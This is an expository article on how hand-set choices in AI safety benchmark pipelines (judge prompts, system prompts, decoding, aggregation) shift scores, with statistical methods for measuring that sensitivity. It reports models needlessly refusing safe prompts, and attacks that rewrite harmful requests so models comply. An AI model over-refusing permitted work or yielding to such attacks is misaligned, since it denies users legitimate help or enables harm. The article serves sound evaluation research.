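# Sensitivity analysis of hand-tuned evaluation pipelines for AI safety benchmarks

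## How a safety benchmark score is produced and where choices enter

A safety benchmark is a standard set of prompts or tasks and a procedure that turns a model's responses into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how often an AI model helps with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, or whether it has abilities that could be dangerous. The score depends on the model, but also on the evaluation software and its settings, and people chose most of those settings by hand. Sensitivity analysis means changing the settings systematically and recording how the score changes.

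The AI model under test is the *target model*. The *evaluation pipeline* is the full chain of steps from the test items to the reported score, and a *configuration* is one complete set of choices for every adjustable step. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score S of a model m as a series of nested functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the dataset, P is how the prompt presents each item, I is the procedure for generating responses, E is the extraction and scoring of answers, and A is the rule that combines the results. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which test knowledge and analysis rather than safe behaviour but go through the same stages as safety benchmarks. They looked for nine settings in each benchmark, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 from the documentation.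 Of these, 36 were undocumented, and for the other eight the documentation conflicted with the released materials.

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on this problem. *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), contains 510 harmful behaviours and measures how often an attack gets a model to attempt them. *AILuminate*, described by Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), is an industry benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories and gives a final grade between Poor and Excellent. *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), tests for needless refusals with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones (such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes. TruthfulQA contains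 questions to which many people believe a false answer. METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems work on their own, has a suite of mainly software and research tasks, with estimates of how long each takes a skilled person.

### One request through the pipeline

One HarmBench item is a request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, that starts when a USB stick is plugged in. To write such items, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write behaviours that, in their judgement, most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. They also removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, so a request for a plain encryption function would not qualify. MLCommons bought its prompts from three suppliers and specified two imaginary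 users, one who asks outright and one who offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker, and adding a more skilled user might well give worse results for the same model.

Evaluators often shrink the item set further to save money. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found evaluations that used as few as 40 prompts, and many papers included little or no explanation of how evaluators chose the subset.

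The target model rarely receives the request alone. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a system prompt may add standing instructions. In HarmBench, an attack method may also rewrite the request to keep the model from refusing it. These changes to the input can alter the model's behaviour a good deal, even though the model itself stays the same. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest with its original system prompt and 14% without it. If a results table gives only the model's name, readers cannot tell which figure to expect.

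Next the model writes its response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random, with a temperature setting that controls how likely it is to pick less probable ones. HarmBench uses greedy decoding and a length of 512 tokens. Earlier papers used different lengths, and Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change an attack's measured success by up to 30% under the simple text-matching scores then in use. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, one benchmark's paper specified random sampling, but its released code in effect defaulted to greedy decoding. One model's score differed by 40 percentage points between the two.

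Some benchmark items, such as a request for a keylogger, need only a single reply from the model. Testing whether a model can carry out a long task, as METR's suite does, also requires a *scaffold*, which is software that lets the model use tools, split up tasks or call itself repeatedly. Evaluators have to decide which tools to include, how many steps to allow and what should happen after a failed command. A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail, and on a test of dangerous capability that failure can make the model appear safer than it is.

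Most safety benchmarks use a *judge*, a model that labels or grades the target model's responses. HarmBench's main judge is a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. Under their criteria, a clear attempt at harmful code, such as a keylogger, counts as a success for the attacker even if the code does not work, because they wanted to measure the target model's safeguards separately from its programming skill. An evaluator who cared mainly about real-world damage could reasonably score broken code differently.

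AILuminate instead treats a response about a crime as unacceptable if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime. General information too indirect to act on is acceptable unless the user has shown malicious intent. Several judge models apply these rules together, and MLCommons keeps their identity secret so that developers cannot use them as a filter to obtain a perfect grade. In HELM Safety, another evaluation framework, the judge rates each reply on a three-level scale. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) cautions that for small models, whose replies are often short and hard to interpret, these labels may partly reflect how difficult the reply was to grade. Zhang (2026) observes in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that evaluators typically treat the judge's model and prompt as a fixed implementation detail. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as BBQ do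 not need a judge, but they need a rule for extracting the chosen answer, and the rule can miss an answer phrased in an unexpected way.

Human graders also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues graded XSTest responses themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but still answers. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its rate of needless refusal is 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

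Last comes aggregation. In HarmBench the judge's verdict c is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not, and the attack success rate for a behaviour is the average over its N test cases:

attack success rate = (1/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

Averaging results into a single score involves two decisions. The first is how to weight the items. HarmBench's 400 text behaviours comprise 200 standard requests, 100 about copyright and 100 that come with background material, so the standard requests get half the weight in an average over behaviours and a third in an average over the three types. The second is how to count replies that the pipeline cannot read. On one cybersecurity task, Berriche and colleagues found only two readable answers among 1,000 from the model Gemma-4. Both were correct, so the model scores 100% if unreadable answers are excluded and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong. On a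 benchmark of harmful requests, a pipeline that counts empty replies as refusals would make a malfunctioning model look safe.

How much work it takes to test a choice depends on where it enters this chain. An evaluator can apply a new scoring rule or averaging method to stored responses, so any change in the score comes from the new rule or method. Testing a new template or temperature requires generating new responses.

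### Random error and design choices

A score based on a limited number of prompts contains random error. A different sample of prompts from the same source would have given a slightly different score, as would another run if the model's responses vary. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the estimated success rate is 50%, and Beyer and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 41.7% to 58.3%. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the width of that interval.

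A design choice works differently, because the same choice applies to every item. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator has two equally sensible wordings of the judge's prompt. Over an unlimited supply of items, the judge would label 20% of a model's responses harmful under wording A and 30% under wording B. The evaluator picks one wording, tests n items and reports the usual interval,

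p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share of harmful responses. With nothing to favour either wording, a natural figure to aim for is the average of the two, 25%. The table gives the interval when the observed share equals the long-run rate, and then how often an interval would contain 25% if the evaluator picked the wording by tossing a coin.

| Items | Interval under wording A | Interval under wording B | Intervals that contain 25% |
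|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 21.0% to 39.0% | about 78% |
| 400 | 16.1% to 23.9% | 25.5% to 34.5% | about 34% |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 29.1% to 30.9% | almost none |

The ten-point gap between the wordings is as large with 10,000 items as with 100. The formula for the interval does not account for the judge's prompt, so adding items narrows the interval around whichever rate the chosen wording produces, without reducing the error from that choice.

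Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise found that the usual confidence intervals missed the target value more often as the number of items grew, in simulations that included variation from prompts, judges and temperature. For a safety test built on 141 prompt–response pairs from AILuminate, nominal 95% intervals covered the target value only 80% of the time. Of the 13 benchmarks Messing surveyed, some report intervals for the choice of items, but none separates out the variation due to prompt wording or temperature.

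Averaging can reduce the error from some design choices but not others. Messing treats prompt wordings as a sample from the many that someone might have written, so averaging over more of them reduces that part of the error. Messing treats temperature and the choice of judge model as fixed decisions with no natural population to sample from, and the remedy is to report how much the result depends on them. Adding benchmark items reduces neither the error from prompt wording nor the dependence on these fixed decisions. The classification depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know, since someone who cares about only one wording has no reason to average over others.

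### Whether the score moves, whether the conclusion changes, and which setting is right

The simplest result of a sensitivity analysis is the *swing*, the difference in percentage points between a model's highest and lowest scores across configurations. Its size depends on the *envelope*, the set of configurations the analyst counts as reasonable. Some of the largest published figures come from settings that few people would defend. Berriche and colleagues report a benchmark that stopped a model's output at the first line break. One model, which begins with a passage of reasoning, was cut off before it answered, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. This case is good evidence that published benchmarks contain serious faults, but poor evidence of how far competent evaluators would differ. The two ways of counting partial refusals in XSTest are a better guide to that.

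A judge's prompt can change scores substantially without changing which models look safer. Zhang applied 12 wordings of a judge's prompt to responses from six target models on 400 HarmBench behaviours. The measured rate of harmful responses shifted by up to 24.2 points, but the models mostly kept the same order. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones) was 0.89. With six models and no ties, that is an average of fewer than one reversed pair out of fifteen. A *ranking flip* is a change of configuration that reverses which of two models scores better. For a claim such as "model A is safer than model B", ranking flips matter more than the size of the shift in scores. A claim that a model stays below a fixed rate of harmful responses is more vulnerable to such shifts, because a stricter judge can push every model over the limit without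 changing their order.

Neither result shows which configuration is correct. In the invented example above, an analyst could be certain that the wordings differ by ten points and still not know whether 20% or 30% is closer to the truth. Finding out requires outside evidence, usually labels from people. Messing had such labels for 50 responses about political institutions, with nine people judging which country each response favoured. Single configurations of an automated pipeline agreed with the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, better than most single configurations, but the average would still contain any bias the judges share.

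Human labels can also be unreliable. The nine raters in Messing's data agreed with one another only moderately, whereas the graders of XSTest agreed on at least 93.8% of responses for every model. People recognise a refusal more easily than a political slant, so agreement with human labels is stronger evidence that a judge is right when it is labelling refusals.

Agreement with human labels shows that the pipeline labels responses correctly, but not that the benchmark measures safety. A score can be stable without being a valid measure of safety. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect result on HarmBench under almost any configuration but would be useless, which is why XSTest tests for excessive refusal. Validity also depends on the items. In a small check, one of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful prompts,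 and found answers to half of them. A model that answers those requests adds little to what a search engine offers, even if the pipeline consistently counts its answers as harmful.

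## Methods for varying a pipeline: ablations, factorial designs and sensitivity indices

A pipeline with ten adjustable steps and two reasonable options at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Testing all of them on 400 items would take 409,600 responses per model, so most sensitivity analysis methods are designed to draw conclusions about the 1,024 from fewer runs. A run is one pass of the whole benchmark under one configuration. If only four of the ten choices change the responses and the other six affect only scoring, the evaluator needs 16 sets of responses and can score each set in 64 ways.

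An invented example with two choices is enough to show how the methods differ. Choice A is to leave out the target model's system prompt. Choice B is to let responses run longer before the software cuts them off. The rates of harmful responses are:

| | Short limit | Long limit (B) |
|---|---|---|
| With system prompt | 10% | 14% |
| Without system prompt (A) | 12% | 30% |

A plausible explanation for the jump to 30% is that the model complies more often without its system prompt but starts with a long preamble, and the short limit cuts off many of these responses before they reach anything harmful.

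### One choice at a time, and ablation

The simplest method is to change one choice at a time from a baseline configuration, recording each score and undoing the change before making the next. For k two-way choices this takes k + 1 runs, which is 3 in the example and 11 for ten choices. From the baseline of 10%, A adds 2 points and B adds 4, so adding the effects predicts 10 + 2 + 4 = 16% with both. The actual score is 30%. The 14-point difference is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the setting of another. Because this method never combines two changes, it would miss the interaction even with more items.

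In an *ablation*, the evaluator starts with the complete pipeline and removes or replaces one component at a time. Starting from 30%, restoring the system prompt lowers the rate by 16 points and restoring the short limit lowers it by 18. These effects add up to 34 points, although the baseline rate is only 20 points lower. Measured from the baseline, the effects of the same two choices added up to 6 points. An ablation table therefore describes the effects of single changes to one configuration, and these need not add up to the total difference between configurations.

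One extra run with every choice changed at once can reveal interactions. In the example, this run returns 30%, while the sum of the individual effects predicts 16%. With ten choices, the extra run raises the total from 11 runs to 12. A mismatch does not identify which choices interact. Interactions in opposite directions can also cancel, so a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

Changing one thing at a time is still the right method for some jobs, such as measuring how a single repair affects a particular pipeline. An example is fixing a pipeline that cuts responses off at the first line break, like the one Berriche and colleagues found.

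### Factorial designs

A *full factorial design* runs every combination, 2ᵏ of them when each choice has two options. The main effect of a choice is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

A: (12 + 30)/2 − (10 + 14)/2 = 21 − 12 = 9 points

B: (14 + 30)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 22 − 11 = 11 points

All four runs contribute to both estimates, which makes better use of the data than comparing each change with a single baseline run. The design also measures the interaction. Leaving out the system prompt adds 2 points under the short limit and 16 under the long one, a difference of 14.

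Interactions are harder to measure precisely than main effects. If each of the four rates came from a separate sample of 100 items, the 95% interval for the 14-point interaction would run from about −0.2 to 28.2, so the evaluator could not quite rule out zero interaction. With 400 items per configuration, it would run from 6.9 to 21.1. Using the same items in every configuration usually narrows these intervals, because differences in item difficulty then largely cancel.

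A *fractional factorial design* runs a chosen subset of the combinations. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the example has a third choice, C, the order in which the software sends the items, and that C has no effect at all. A full design needs eight runs. A half-size design might switch C on when A and B are both on or both off, and switch it off otherwise:

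| A | B | C | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | 10% |
| on | off | off | 12% |
| off | on | off | 14% |
| on | on | on | 30% |

The average is 20% with C on and 13% with C off, so C appears to add 7 points even though it has no effect. The difference comes from the interaction between A and B, which this design cannot separate from the effect of C.

Running a larger fraction of the possible combinations separates more of the effects. For ten choices with two options each, a standard 16-run design mixes main effects with interactions between pairs of choices. A 32-run design separates the main effects from those interactions but leaves some of the interactions mixed with each other. With 128 runs, an evaluator can estimate all ten main effects and all 45 pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more choices are small.

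The assumption that higher-order interactions are negligible can fail. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) measures how accurately researchers can tell from a model's internal states whether code is correct. An interaction among three choices (where in the model to take the reading, how to frame the test and which benchmark to use) accounted for 11% of the variance in accuracy. A design that assumed no such interactions would have attributed that variance to something else. The analysis has the same structure as a sensitivity analysis of a safety benchmark, although the paper doesn't study safety.

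### Morris screening

In 1991 Max Morris published a method for finding the choices that hardly matter when there are too many to test in every combination. The evaluator starts from a random configuration and changes the choices one at a time in random order, without changing any of them back. The change in the score at each step is one *elementary effect* of the choice that changed. Each path through k choices takes k + 1 runs, and the evaluator repeats the process from r starting points, which takes r(k + 1) runs, or 110 runs for ten paths through ten choices.

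In the two-choice example, a path that starts from the baseline and changes A first gives elementary effects of 2 for A and 18 for B. If B changes first, the effects are 4 for B and 16 for A. A's effects average 9 points, the same as its main effect, and the spread between 2 and 16 suggests that A's effect depends on something else. Evaluators usually average the absolute sizes of the effects, because a choice that adds 8 points in half the configurations and subtracts 8 in the other half would otherwise appear to have no effect.

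The spread does not identify which other choice is involved. It can also come from sampling error, since every elementary effect is the difference between two noisy scores. With ten two-way choices, ten paths require almost as many runs as the 128-run fraction, and the fraction gives more information. Morris screening is more attractive when there are dozens of choices, or when a choice such as temperature has many possible values.

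### Variance shares and Sobol indices

Variance-based analysis treats the configuration as a random draw and divides the variance of the score among the choices. Ilya Sobol' gave his name to the resulting indices. In the example, let each of the four configurations be equally likely. The mean rate is 16.5%, and the variance is the average squared distance from it:

(6.5² + 4.5² + 2.5² + 13.5²)/4 = 62.75

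The next step is to fix one choice at each of its settings in turn and measure how much the average score changes. For A the two averages are 12 and 21. Each lies 4.5 points from the overall mean, so their variance is 4.5² = 20.25. For B the averages are 11 and 22, and their variance is 5.5² = 30.25. The rest of the total variance comes from the interaction between A and B.

| Source | Variance | Share |
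|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20.25 | 32% |
| B alone | 30.25 | 48% |
| Interaction of A and B | 12.25 | 20% |
| Total | 62.75 | 100% |

The share for a single choice is its *first-order index*. In the notation of gsa-module's *Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, part of the manual for a software package, it is the variance of the conditional mean divided by the total variance:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

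where Y is the score, Xᵢ is the setting of choice i and E is an average over all the other choices. The *total-order index* adds every interaction in which the choice takes part. For A it is 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52, and for B it is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. The two sum to 1.20 because both include the interaction.

mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, from the documentation of another package, gives an equivalent formula:

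Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for the settings of all choices except i. In words, it is the expected share of the variance that would be left if the evaluator fixed everything else. This gives a check on the arithmetic. Under the short limit the scores with and without A are 10 and 12, with a variance of 1. Under the long limit they are 14 and 30, with a variance of 64. The average is 32.5, and 32.5/62.75 is 0.52.

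An evaluator can use the first-order index to decide which choice to settle first, but needs the total-order index to decide that a choice is safe to ignore, because a choice can have no effect on average and still change the effects of others. In the study of code correctness, the choice of benchmark accounted for less than 1% of the variance by itself, but all the terms that included it accounted for about 47%. An evaluator with only the first-order figure might have dropped the benchmark from the analysis.

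Variance shares can make an interaction look modest. The 14 points that one-at-a-time variation missed account for only 20% of the variance here, because averaging moves part of the interaction into the main effects. The 9-point main effect of A, for example, is the average of its effects of 2 and 16 points. Variance shares also don't show scale. A choice could account for 90% of the variance in a score that barely changes, so reports of the shares should include the total spread, here a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

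When the full grid is too large, evaluators can estimate the indices by sampling. *Saltelli Algorithm* describes a method of Jansen's for the total-order index. The evaluator draws M random configurations, redraws only choice i in each one, and estimates the numerator of Tᵢ as half the average squared change in the score. Estimating both indices for every choice usually takes M(k + 2) runs. With ten choices and M = 500, this is 6,000 runs, nearly six times the full grid of 1,024, so sampling makes sense only for pipelines with more choices or more settings for each. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, call computing cost critical in this kind of work, and it matters a great deal to an evaluator who pays for every response.

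These calculations treat each score as exact. With real benchmarks, sampling error adds to the variance. Evaluators who want to separate out that error, or to treat the items as a source of variation, usually fit a random-effects model.

### Surrogate models and Shapley values

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test only a sample of configurations and fit a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings. The evaluator can then use it to predict scores for all 1,024 configurations with very little computation. A regression with an intercept, ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions has 56 coefficients, so it needs at least 56 runs, and in practice many more. Machine-learning methods such as random forests do not require the evaluator to list interactions in advance, but they still need data in which those interactions occur.

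In the example, a regression without an interaction term fits the three one-at-a-time runs perfectly but wrongly predicts 16% for the fourth configuration. A perfect fit to the runs used to build the surrogate is no evidence that it is accurate for other configurations. The evaluator therefore has to hold out some configurations, including some with several changes at once, and compare the surrogate's predictions with the real scores.

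*Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, divide the difference between two configurations among the choices. The method averages the effect of each choice over every order in which someone could make the changes. For k choices, the value for choice i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s!(k − s − 1)!/k! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where f is the score, S runs over all sets of the other choices and s is the number of choices in S. In the example there are two orders. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9. B adds 4 or 18, for a value of 11. The values sum to the full 20-point difference, which neither the one-at-a-time effects (6) nor the ablation effects (34) did. Ten choices have more than 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 distinct configurations, and a surrogate can supply all the scores.

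Shapley values add up to the total difference, but they average over effects that may differ widely. Leaving out the system prompt changes the rate by either 2 or 16 points, depending on the configuration, and never by the average of 9. Someone deciding whether to leave out the prompt needs to know which effect applies. Shapley values are therefore better suited to summarizing why two published scores differ than to making a decision about one setting.

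| Method | Runs for ten two-way choices | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, or ablation | 11 | misses them |
| Fractional factorial | 16, 32 or 128 | separates pairs only in the largest |
| Morris screening, ten paths | 110 | signals that some exist |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | measures all of them |
| Sobol indices by sampling, M = 500 | 6,000 | measures each choice's total |
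| Surrogate with all pairs | at least 56 | depends on the runs and the fitted model |

### Swing and rank agreement

The indices above describe one model's score. A simpler summary is the swing, the largest estimate minus the smallest, which in the example is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The vibration ratio divides the largest estimate by the smallest and gives 3. The two measures can give different impressions when rates are low, since a rise from 1% to 3% has the same ratio but a swing of only 2 points.

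The swing depends on the two most extreme results, so it tends to grow with the number of configurations even when no choice matters. Suppose the true rate is 20% under all 1,024 configurations and each run uses its own sample of 400 items. Each score then has a standard error of 2 points, and chance alone produces an expected gap of about 13 points between the highest and lowest. Using the same items in every run would reduce this gap, but a swing is still hard to interpret without an estimate of sampling error.

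When models are compared, the model becomes another factor in the design. Suppose a second model has rates of 13% at the baseline, 15% with A, 17% with B and 19% with both. The first model is safer by 3 points in three of the four configurations, but less safe by 11 points in the fourth. The second model is therefore safer on average, with a mean rate of 16% against 16.5%, even though the first is safer in most configurations.

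A pipeline choice that shifts every model's score by the same amount cannot change their ranking. The ranking changes only if the model and the configuration interact, and many interactions only widen or narrow the gap between models. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) divides the variance in its results into the effects of the language model, the method used to rewrite search queries, and the interaction between them. It warns that one method's advantage over another may not carry over to a different language model. The interaction term also includes residual noise, so it gives an upper estimate of how much the comparison between methods depends on the language model.

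In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this kind of interaction among older models. They compared five ways of determining which answer a model had chosen. Scoring the probability of the answer's label worked best for three of the four models, but free generation worked slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

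Kendall's τ, the rank correlation in Zhang's study of judge prompts, is based on pairs of models. Count the pairs in the same order under both configurations (C) and the pairs in opposite orders (D), and compute

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

for n models without ties. Five models make ten pairs, and one swap between neighbours gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With only two models, τ is either 1 or −1. The measure ignores how far apart the models are, so swapping two nearly tied models costs as much as reversing a large gap between neighbours. A high average can also conceal a flip in the one pair that a buyer or regulator cares about. For a claim about two particular models, the gap between them under each configuration is more informative than τ.

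Variance shares can show how much a comparison depends on the pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calculates them for automatic scores of how interpretable a model's internal features are. Researchers use these scores to compare architectures. On one measure for the model Apertus-8B, the choice of text corpus contributed 50% of the variance and the architecture contributed 11%, its largest share on any measure for this model.

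### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists faced the same problem when analyzing experiments, and two of their methods now appear in AI evaluation. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed running the analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. The test case was a published finding that the link between women's fertility and their religiosity depended on relationship status. The published analysis of the first study, with 275 women, gave a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

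Steegen et al. listed five choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether "dating" counts as being in a relationship. These made 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which they removed 60 as inconsistent. Evaluation pipelines also have inconsistent combinations, such as greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7. Only 7 of Steegen et al.'s remaining 120 combinations gave a statistically significant result. In a second study, 88 of 210 did, and a grid of all the p-values showed that much of the variation came from how relationships and fertility were defined. Steegen et al. recommended better measurement rather than concluding that the effect was absent. For example, rewording the ambiguous answer about dating would have cut the 120 combinations to 40.

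Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. The analyst first lists the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. The analyst then estimates them all, or a random subset of a few thousand if there are too many, and plots the results from lowest to highest. Marks beneath each point show the choices behind it, so a reader can see which choices cluster at either end. Finally, the analyst tests whether the whole set of results could have arisen with no real effect.

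Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of these, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because all 1,728 used the same storms and so were far from independent. To break any link between names and deaths, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and recomputed the whole curve each time. Results as one-sided as the real ones were not unusual (p = 0.156). Only 37 of the real specifications were statistically significant, and 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets produced at least that many. A finding that employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names passed the same test easily, with 85 of 90 specifications significant.

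The same caution applies to claims such as "model A was safer in 95% of configurations". The configurations usually share the same items, and sometimes the same responses, so their results are not independent. An evaluator could adapt the shuffling test by randomly swapping the two models' results on each item, making the same swaps in every configuration, and checking how often either model then comes out safer in at least 95% of configurations.

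*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has already applied specification curves to safety evaluation. It lists 29 analytic dimensions and reports a primary curve of 18 specifications and an exploratory set of 384.

### The dispute over choosing the envelope

All these methods take the envelope as given, and their results can depend on it. In the running example, the swing is 2 points if the evaluator allows only the short limit, 16 if only the long limit, and 20 if both. The short limit hides harmful text from the judge, which is a serious argument for excluding it, but the calculation can't determine whether to do so.

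Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that carelessly chosen envelopes make sound findings look fragile. Five two-way choices produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better at each choice, only one combination, about 3% of the total, uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. The average result over such a set is therefore a poor guide to the result of the best analysis. They point to a study of adolescents' wellbeing that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, but they estimate that a single item from it had a reliability of about 0.14. An envelope of 40-prompt subsets of a safety benchmark would have a similar defect, because much of its variation would come from small samples.

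An envelope can also make a weak result look solid. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary analyst who computes the mean of a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different point near the mean each time. The results agree almost perfectly, but their agreement proves nothing. Padding an analysis with nearly identical options can dilute averages, variances and percentages, while a single bad option can inflate the swing. In the two-choice example, suppose the evaluator tests nine nearly identical short limits and one long one. The swing is still 20 points, but the variance falls from 62.75 to about 18, and the share of configurations with a rate above 20% falls from one in four to one in twenty.

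One answer from defenders of these methods is to justify every option by documented practice. Steegen et al. took their alternatives, where possible, from earlier papers by the same research group, which made it hard for the group to call them unreasonable. But published practice includes mistakes, as the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks showed. When there is evidence that a documented option is faulty, it still belongs in an analysis of how far published scores might vary for the same model, but it should be excluded if the aim is to learn about the model itself.

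The evaluator can also fix the list in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers register the whole curve before seeing results, and Linde and colleagues would first have independent experts review the options and remove poor ones. This prevents anyone from choosing an envelope based on the answer it gives, but registering a poor list does not improve it.

Another approach is to report results for core options and stress options separately. Core options are those a competent evaluator could choose with no strong reason to prefer another. Stress options are unusual or doubtful settings that show where the pipeline breaks. Del Giudice and Gangestad offer a way to sort options by distinguishing choices whose options are equivalent in principle, choices where one option is better, and choices where nobody knows which option is better. Only equivalent options belong in the same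 analysis. Clearly inferior options should be dropped, and uncertain ones should be studied in separate, openly exploratory work.

When Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of politicians' speeches, they found it hard to decide whether different text-classification algorithms were equivalent. The original researchers had picked the most accurate one on a test set. Linde and colleagues kept the others in, partly because overall accuracy does not show whether errors fall evenly across political parties. Choosing a judge for a safety benchmark raises the same difficulty, because the judge that agrees most often with human labels may still be more lenient towards one target model's style of answer.

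The objection is strongest against summaries that depend on which configurations the envelope includes, such as "the result held in 60% of configurations". It is weaker when two individually defensible configurations rank two models in opposite orders by more than sampling error can explain, because removing other configurations leaves that disagreement in place. The hurricane study shows how an analyst can avoid much of the argument. Critics had disputed the original researchers' choice of storms and control variables. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even when they kept the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect statistically insignificant.

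## Dividing a score's variance among items, prompts, judges and settings

Sobol indices divide up the variation between whole benchmark scores. An evaluator can also estimate how much items, prompts and judges contribute to the variation between individual labels, each of which records one judge's verdict on one response. The evaluator can then use these estimates to predict the error of an untried design, such as one with twice as many items or a second judge.

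### Generalizability theory

The method comes from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and recent AI papers usually cite Robert Brennan's textbook, *Generalizability Theory* (2001). For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the questions and the marker. The pupil is the *object of measurement*. Questions and markers are *facets*, meaning conditions that could have been different without changing what the examiners wanted to know.

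A facet is *random* if its levels stand in for a larger set, as items and prompt wordings usually do. It is *fixed* if the analyst cares only about the levels tested, such as the temperature at which a product runs. Differences among levels count as error when the facet is random but not when it is fixed. Treating a facet as fixed limits the conclusion to the levels tested.

The analyst first does a *generalizability study*, running every item with every prompt and every judge and estimating a variance component for each source. The analyst then does a *decision study*, putting those components into a formula that predicts the precision of a different design.

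### Messing's model and projection formula

Messing adapts this theory to pipelines built on language models and calls the result *total evaluation error*. The model describes the score Y that judge m gives item i under prompt wording v, at temperature h, on repeat r:

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ

Here μ is the overall average and every other term is a departure from it. When the model is used to describe a judge, an item is a prompt together with a target model's response to it, and v is the wording of the instructions to the judge. The table explains each term, and its last column gives the number that divides that term's variance in a new design with N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats at one temperature.

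| Term | Meaning | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | some items score higher than others | N |
| φᵥ | some wordings raise scores overall | V |
| τₕ | temperature shifts scores overall | none (fixed) |
| λₘ | some judges are stricter overall | M |
| (αφ)ᵢᵥ | a wording affects some items more than others | N × V |
| (ατ)ᵢₕ | temperature affects some items more than others | N |
| (φτ)ᵥₕ | temperature changes the effect of a wording | V |
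| (αλ)ᵢₘ | judges disagree about particular items | N × M |
| (φλ)ᵥₘ | a wording affects some judges more than others | V × M |
| ε | more complicated interactions | N × V × M |
| ρ | identical calls give different answers | N × V × M × R |

The variance of the final average is the sum of these components, each over its divisor:

Var(θ̂) = σ²α/N + σ²φ/V + σ²λ/M + σ²αφ/(NV) + σ²ατ/N + σ²φτ/V + σ²αλ/(NM) + σ²φλ/(VM) + σ²ε/(NVM) + σ²ρ/(NVMR)

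The 95% interval is the average ± 1.96 × √Var(θ̂). The number of repeats R appears only in the last term, so repeating identical calls reduces only that term. Adding items doesn't change the terms for wording, judge, wording with temperature, and wording with judge, because none of the four includes the number of items N.

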